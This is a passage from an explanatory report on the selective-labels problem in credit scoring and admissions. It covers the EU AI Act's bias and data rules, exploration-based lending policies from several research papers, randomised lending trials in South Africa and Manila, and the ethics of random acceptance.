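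*Article 10* requires the companies that develop such systems to examine their data for possible biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. This standard is hard for a lender to meet because its repayment records leave out everyone it refused. The article doesn't name a fairness measure, so it doesn't settle whether a bank with equal predictive values but unequal true positive rates across groups has a bias to correct.

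To compare groups, a company has to know who belongs to them. EU data protection law generally forbids companies from processing data about ethnicity, health, religion and some other sensitive matters. The Act lets developers of high-risk systems do so in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended this permission in July 2026 to companies that use high-risk systems and to those that develop or use other AI systems. It does not oblige these companies to check for bias. They may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete them once they have corrected the bias.

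The permission is for finding and correcting bias, so it probably does not let a lender use health or ethnicity as an ordinary predictor of repayment. It helps an auditor measure the gap between two groups more than it helps a lender close it with richer data.

The main duties were due to take effect for credit scoring and admissions on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they take effect on 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management.

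Many systems will be exempt for longer. If a lender puts a scoring model into use before December 2027, the rules for high-risk systems will not cover it unless its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include some universities' systems, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

### Privacy and cost

The variables that helped in Reich's experiment are also among the most intrusive. A person in group H would get a loan based on their assets, debts and income, while a person in group L would have to reveal whether their family had enough to eat and whether it received public support. People who need credit can't easily refuse to answer. Using some of the answers is also legally risky for American lenders, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination based on marital status or income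 from public assistance.

European regulators raised a related concern when the Commission proposed to allow wider use of sensitive data to counter bias. The EU's data protection bodies recommended that this still be allowed only when strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, the National Law Review reported. The final regulation kept the test of strict necessity. In the US, lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race except for mortgages. This restriction protects people from one kind of discrimination but makes disparities in other loans harder to detect.

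A lender can reduce the intrusion by asking for records closely related to repayment, such as rent payments, and by making disclosure optional. But the lender may then hold it against applicants if they don't disclose. Dartmouth's experience suggests that disadvantaged applicants are also more likely to misjudge when disclosure would help them.

Extra data can hurt the people they describe. In the loan example, the bank asks for rent records only from people it would otherwise refuse, so nobody can lose a loan because of them. If it asked everyone in group L, it might identify and refuse some of the 30 borrowers who now get loans and default, but it might also refuse some who would have repaid, because a late rent payment made them look riskier than they are.

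Whether a lender will do any of this voluntarily depends on the cost. The rent records raise the bank's profit by 45, but the bank has to check 700 people, so checking is profitable only if each check costs less than about 6% of what a repaid loan earns. Checking could easily be worthwhile for a mortgage, but might not be for a small personal loan. If the bank checked only the people closest to the cutoff, it would spend less but miss some qualified applicants further down.

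The lender also may not keep the whole benefit. A borrower who repays a first loan builds a credit history that other lenders can see, and one of them may offer a better rate on the next loan. This gives the first lender less reason to pay for the search. A shared source of data, such as rent payments reported to credit bureaus, would spread the cost among lenders and spare applicants from proving the same things to each one, though it would also record tenants' missed payments.

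## Accepting some people to learn their outcomes

Rent records help the bank only if it knows how rent payments relate to repayment among the people it refuses. It can't learn this from its own files, which hold outcomes only for borrowers. To find out, it has to lend to some people it would normally turn down.

### Mistakes that nobody discovers

If a bank is too optimistic about a group, it lends to the group's members, some of them default, and the next version of its model gives the group lower scores, but if it is too pessimistic, it lends to none of them and gets no evidence that it was wrong. The bank's decisions determine the data behind its later decisions, which creates a feedback loop. *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) describes the same loop in policing and in hiring, where an employer learns how well people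 work only by employing them.

Suppose 1,000 people from a fourth group, N, apply to the bank in the loan example every year. They moved to the country recently, and 900 of them would repay. The bank built its model on records that include nobody like them, and the model gives them all a score of 0.6. The cutoff is 0.86, so the bank refuses them all. A year later it retrains the model on its new repayment records, which still include nobody from group N, so the score stays at 0.6.

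Now suppose the bank lends to a random 5% of group N, or 50 people a year. As before, a repaid loan earns 1 and a default costs 6.

| Years | Loans to group N | Usual range of the measured repayment rate | Total profit | Total profit if only 60% would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 82% to 98% | 15 | −90 |
| 2 | 100 | 84% to 96% | 30 | −180 |
| 4 | 200 | 86% to 94% | 60 | −360 |

One year is enough to show that 0.6 is far too low, but it takes about four years to be confident that the true rate of 90% is above the cutoff of 86%, because the two are so close. There is about a one in eight chance that at least eight of the first 50 borrowers default, which would put the measured rate at 84% or lower. If the bank ended the trial at that point, it would go back to refusing the whole group, and the data would seem to support its mistake. But in each year of the trial, the bank refuses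 855 people who would repay and gives up a profit of 285.

The last column shows the risk the bank estimates before it makes the loans. If its score were right, about 20 of the first 50 loans would default, and the bank would lose 90 on the 50 loans, a third of its yearly profit of 270 from groups H and L. It would then have good reason to stop.

Random lending is much more expensive among people who really are poor risks. If the bank also lent to a random 5% of the 1,100 people it refuses in groups H and L, it would make 55 loans and lose about 215. The 35 loans to group L would give only a rough estimate of the group's true positive rate, usually between 46% and 72%. A random sample of 100 outcomes from group L, like the one used to correct the predicted outcomes, would cost the bank 390, more than a year's profit.

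### Rules that give everyone some chance

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, argue that a lender with a fixed cutoff may never find the best rule, however often it retrains. They prove this for a lender that starts out too strict and whose updated rules never accept a kind of applicant that the previous rule refused. Some common algorithms behave this way because they change a model only when it makes mistakes on the training data, so they leave it unchanged if every borrower repaid.

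Other models extrapolate below the cutoff, but they can also go wrong. Kilbertus and colleagues simulated a new bank that needs 70% of its borrowers to repay. The bank first lends only above some credit score, then fits a model to 10,000 records and lends to anyone whose predicted repayment rate is above 70%. When the initial cutoff was 650 or higher, on a scale from 300 to 820, the resulting rule was almost useless, and more data did not help. These rules still had equal acceptance rates for Black and white applicants, so a fairness check based on acceptance rates would not have flagged them.

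Their solution is an exploring policy, which gives every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. Write π(x) for the probability that a rule accepts someone with file x, and c for the lowest repayment rate at which lending pays. The value of the rule is

value = average over all applicants of π(x) × (P(Y = 1 | x) − c).

A lender can estimate the profit from any new rule π using the outcomes it collected under an old rule π₀, by counting each accepted person π(x)/π₀(x) times. In group N, π₀ is 0.05, so to estimate the profit from lending to everyone, the bank counts each of the 50 borrowers 20 times. Their profit of 15 becomes an estimated 300 a year for the whole group. The calculation fails where π₀ is zero, as it is below a fixed cutoff. It would also work if the bank accepted every twentieth applicant below the cutoff instead of choosing at random.

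Kilbertus and colleagues also propose a "semi-logistic" policy to keep the cost down. The lender accepts everyone above its current line. Just below the line, applicants have a 50% chance of acceptance, which falls to 27% one unit down, 5% three units down and less than 1% five units down. Most of the extra loans therefore go to borderline applicants, who cost less to accept and whose outcomes matter most for deciding where the line should be.

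In a test on the COMPAS records, each rule was updated 200 times. Rules with fixed cutoffs did slightly better at first. After about 100 updates, the exploring rules had the larger total gain, even counting the losses from exploring, and smaller gaps in acceptance rates between white and other defendants. The test treats the COMPAS records as the whole population, although they leave out defendants who stayed in jail.

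### Using the files of refused applicants

Exploration produces few outcomes, and weights as large as 20 make estimates unstable. Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Don't Throw It Away!* that the method of Kilbertus and colleagues ignores the files of everyone it refuses. As a result, the method may treat the same person very differently from one update to the next.

Their alternative starts with a neural network that compresses each file into a few numbers and then reconstructs the file from those numbers and the person's group. Because the network receives the group separately, the compressed numbers do not have to encode the group. The decision-maker first trains the network on a large set of files without outcomes, such as those of all school leavers in a country. It then makes decisions from the compressed numbers, accepts some people by chance, and updates the network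 on both accepted and refused people. It can include refused people because it predicts profit instead of repayment, and the profit from a refused applicant is always zero.

The tests began with a harsh rule that revealed outcomes for only 10% to 18% of people. The table shows the average gain per 100 people over 200 updates and the percentage-point gap in acceptance rates between two groups.

| Method | COMPAS, gain / gap | Credit, gain / gap | Health care, gain / gap |
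|---|---|---|---|
| Rateike and colleagues | 6.2 / 10.4 | 20.3 / 8.2 | 8.0 / 10.1 |
| Kilbertus and colleagues, with a fairness penalty | 3.6 / 10.8 | 19.4 / 10.2 | 6.8 / 11.0 |
| Kilbertus and colleagues, without one | 4.6 / 14.6 | 20.4 / 10.8 | 7.6 / 19.1 |

The higher gain is clearest on the COMPAS data. On the credit data, the gap in acceptance rates is 2 points smaller in the first row than in the second, slightly more than the typical variation between runs (1.6 points). On the other two datasets, the gaps in these rows differ by less than that variation. The method also assumes that the groups have equal true potential and that any difference in recorded outcomes comes from discrimination. This may suit university admissions, the paper's main example. A bank that treated the difference between 66% and 48% in the loan example as a recording error would lend to many people who would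 default.

### Staying fair while learning

A lender that accepts some applicants to learn their outcomes could treat one group worse in the process. Bechavod and colleagues require the gap in false positive rates between groups to stay small at every step, measured over all applicants, including those whose outcomes the lender never sees. At the start, when the lender knows nothing, it can meet this requirement by accepting everyone, because both groups then have a false positive rate of 100%.

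Their algorithm therefore accepts roughly the first √T of the T people who apply. It uses these people's outcomes to discard decision rules with too large a gap, then chooses among the remaining rules while still accepting a few people at random. It makes on the order of √T more mistakes than the best fair rule, and the gap exceeds its target by on the order of 1/T^¼.

Suppose the bank expects 20,000 applicants from groups H and L over ten years. Leaving out constants, which may be large, it would accept the first 141 applicants and keep the gap within about 8 points of its target. Those 141 loans would lose about 284, slightly more than a year's profit. To keep the gap within 4 points of the target, the bank would have to accept about four times as many people. Bechavod and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this trade-off. However, they count both kinds of mistake equally, while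 a default costs the bank six times what a repaid loan earns.

### When applicants respond to the rule

A lending rule also changes the people who apply. Borrowers who repay build better credit records, and applicants may adjust their finances to qualify. Researchers call a model stable if it remains the best one for the population that results from using it. Earlier work showed that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if people respond weakly enough to the model, but it assumed that the lender sees everyone's outcome.

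Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining only on accepted people can end up as far from the stable model as the set of possible models allows, even if nobody changes their behavior in response to the rule. In their example, 10% of applicants are type A, 90% are type B, and all of them would repay. The model has one weight, which can't be negative. A weight of zero gives everyone a score of 0.5, and a larger weight raises type A's score and lowers type B's. The lender accepts anyone who scores at least 0.5. If the lender could see everyone's outcomes, the best weight would be zero, and it would accept all applicants. If it starts with a weight above zero, it lends only to type A. They all repay, and a larger weight fits their records better, so retraining raises the weight to its maximum and lowers type B's score, although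 type B would also have repaid.

The paper's remedy is to train the model on the worst case for each refused person. Suppose that 80% of borrowers with a similar file repay, and that the repayment rate can differ by at most 10 points between files that similar. The refused person's chance of repaying is then between 70% and 90%, and the lender uses whichever end makes the model's error larger. The paper proves that this keeps the model within a fixed distance of the stable one, but not that retraining converges.

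One simulation covered 100,000 loan applicants and 400 rounds of retraining, with credit scores that rose or fell after each decision. The robust method came closest to the stable model and predicted about as well as a lender that saw every outcome. A doubly robust estimator failed completely, probably because a fixed cutoff gives some people no chance of acceptance. When applicants responded more strongly, the expectation-maximization method of Chang and Wiens predicted equally well.

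The method requires an estimate of how fast repayment can change between similar files, which the lender can't get from borrowers alone. An estimate from 2,000 randomly accepted applicants was 0.287, while the true value was 0.15. With this estimate, the model ended up further from the stable one, but its prediction error rose by only 0.001. In this simulation, a small amount of random lending made the remedy usable.

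### Trials with real borrowers

For *Expanding Credit Access* (2007), Karlan and Zinman persuaded a South African lender to reconsider people it had turned down. The lender made four-month loans to working poor people at an annual rate of about 200%. In late 2004, loan officers at eight of its branches sorted rejected first-time applicants into 705 clear rejections and 787 marginal ones. A computer then randomly selected 325 of the marginal applicants for the officers to approve.

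The officers made the loan in only 53% of those cases, partly because their pay depended on how well loans performed. Karlan and Zinman therefore compared all 325, whether or not they had received a loan, with the other 462. Six to twelve months later, the 325 were more likely to have kept their jobs, had higher incomes and were less likely to have gone hungry, but they also reported more depression and stress. After 15 to 27 months they were more likely to have a credit score, and their scores were no worse. A later summary by J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials, also reports more stress but fewer symptoms of depression among men.

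The loans to marginal applicants made a profit, though much less than the lender's ordinary loans. This suggests that the officers had been too strict, at least at these interest rates. A loan of 1,000 rand earned 470 rand in interest, so about two repaid loans covered the loss from a borrower who repaid nothing, compared with six in the loan example. The trial also had selective labels, because the officers chose which of the 325 would get a loan. The borrowers' repayment record therefore does not show how all 787 would have repaid.

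For *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman worked with a lender in Manila that randomly accepted some marginal applicants who ran small businesses. The effects were mixed. They found some evidence that profits rose, apparently because businesses shed unproductive workers, and that borrowers gave up some formal insurance.

*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* reports that a German lender went further and lent to 1,967 people without scoring them. They defaulted at 1.7 times the rate of customers it had accepted normally. The lender normally accepted about 69% of applicants, so if the sample had the same mix of people, those it would have refused defaulted about 3.2 times as often as those it would have accepted. The scorecard was therefore right on average about the people it would have refused, but this does not rule out a smaller group like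 N among them. Kozodoi and colleagues also used a randomised trial as a test set that represents all potential borrowers.

These trials all concern lending, where the stakes of one decision can be small. The median loan in South Africa was $127, and the lender knew the result within months. A college or an employer would have to commit far more to each person and wait longer to learn the outcome.

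### Objections to experimenting on applicants

A loan can harm the person who gets it. If the bank is right about group N, 20 of the first 50 borrowers will default and may face fees and a damaged credit record. Rateike and colleagues repeat a warning that a loan someone can't repay may deepen inequality. The South African borrowers benefited on average, but some may still have ended up worse off. The bank could reduce the harm by making small loans, capping what a defaulter owes or keeping these defaults off credit reports. But borrowers who lose less by defaulting may default more often, and the bank would then learn less about whether they would repay an ordinary loan.

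Consent would help too. The South African applicants did not know that chance had played a part in the decision. A lender could tell applicants that it is unsure whether they will repay and is offering the loan partly to find out, and let them decline.

Another objection is that a lottery treats people with identical files differently. In group N, 50 people get a loan and 950 with the same score do not. Kilbertus and colleagues consider it wasteful, and open to challenge, to refuse someone by chance when the model predicts that they would repay. Their semi-logistic policy avoids this by accepting everyone above the cutoff and using chance only below it. Nobody is worse off than under the fixed cutoff, and people with the same score have the same chance of a loan. The 950 can still ask why the bank did not lend to all of them. The bank's best answer is that it does not yet know whether it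 should, and it can give that answer only until it has enough outcomes to decide.

The usual comparison also makes refusal look safer than it is. A bank that refuses all of group N assumes they would default, though it has no outcomes to support the score it relies on. Each year it refuses 900 people who would have repaid. Most of the harm falls on the people refused, and nobody records it. A lottery moves some of the risk to the bank and produces evidence that could end the refusals. This argument is strong for a group that is missing from the records and weak for people whom the bank has good reason to expect to default. If 20 of the first 50 borrowers defaulted, further random loans would put more people in debt to confirm what the bank already knew.

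In bail and medicine, the experiment may harm people who never applied for anything. Kilbertus and colleagues reject fully random decisions because they would mean releasing defendants by coin flip, and they call for a wider debate about chance in criminal justice. The victim of a crime committed by someone released at random did not agree to the risk. Detaining people who would have behaved well also does serious harm, but courts can often learn about these mistakes by comparing strict and lenient judges, without a lottery. In medicine, the harm depends largely on what the experiment assigns. An extra blood test for a patient whom doctors would not normally test is a small burden and can reveal a missed illness. Assigning places at random on a care programme with limited capacity can take a place from a sicker patient.
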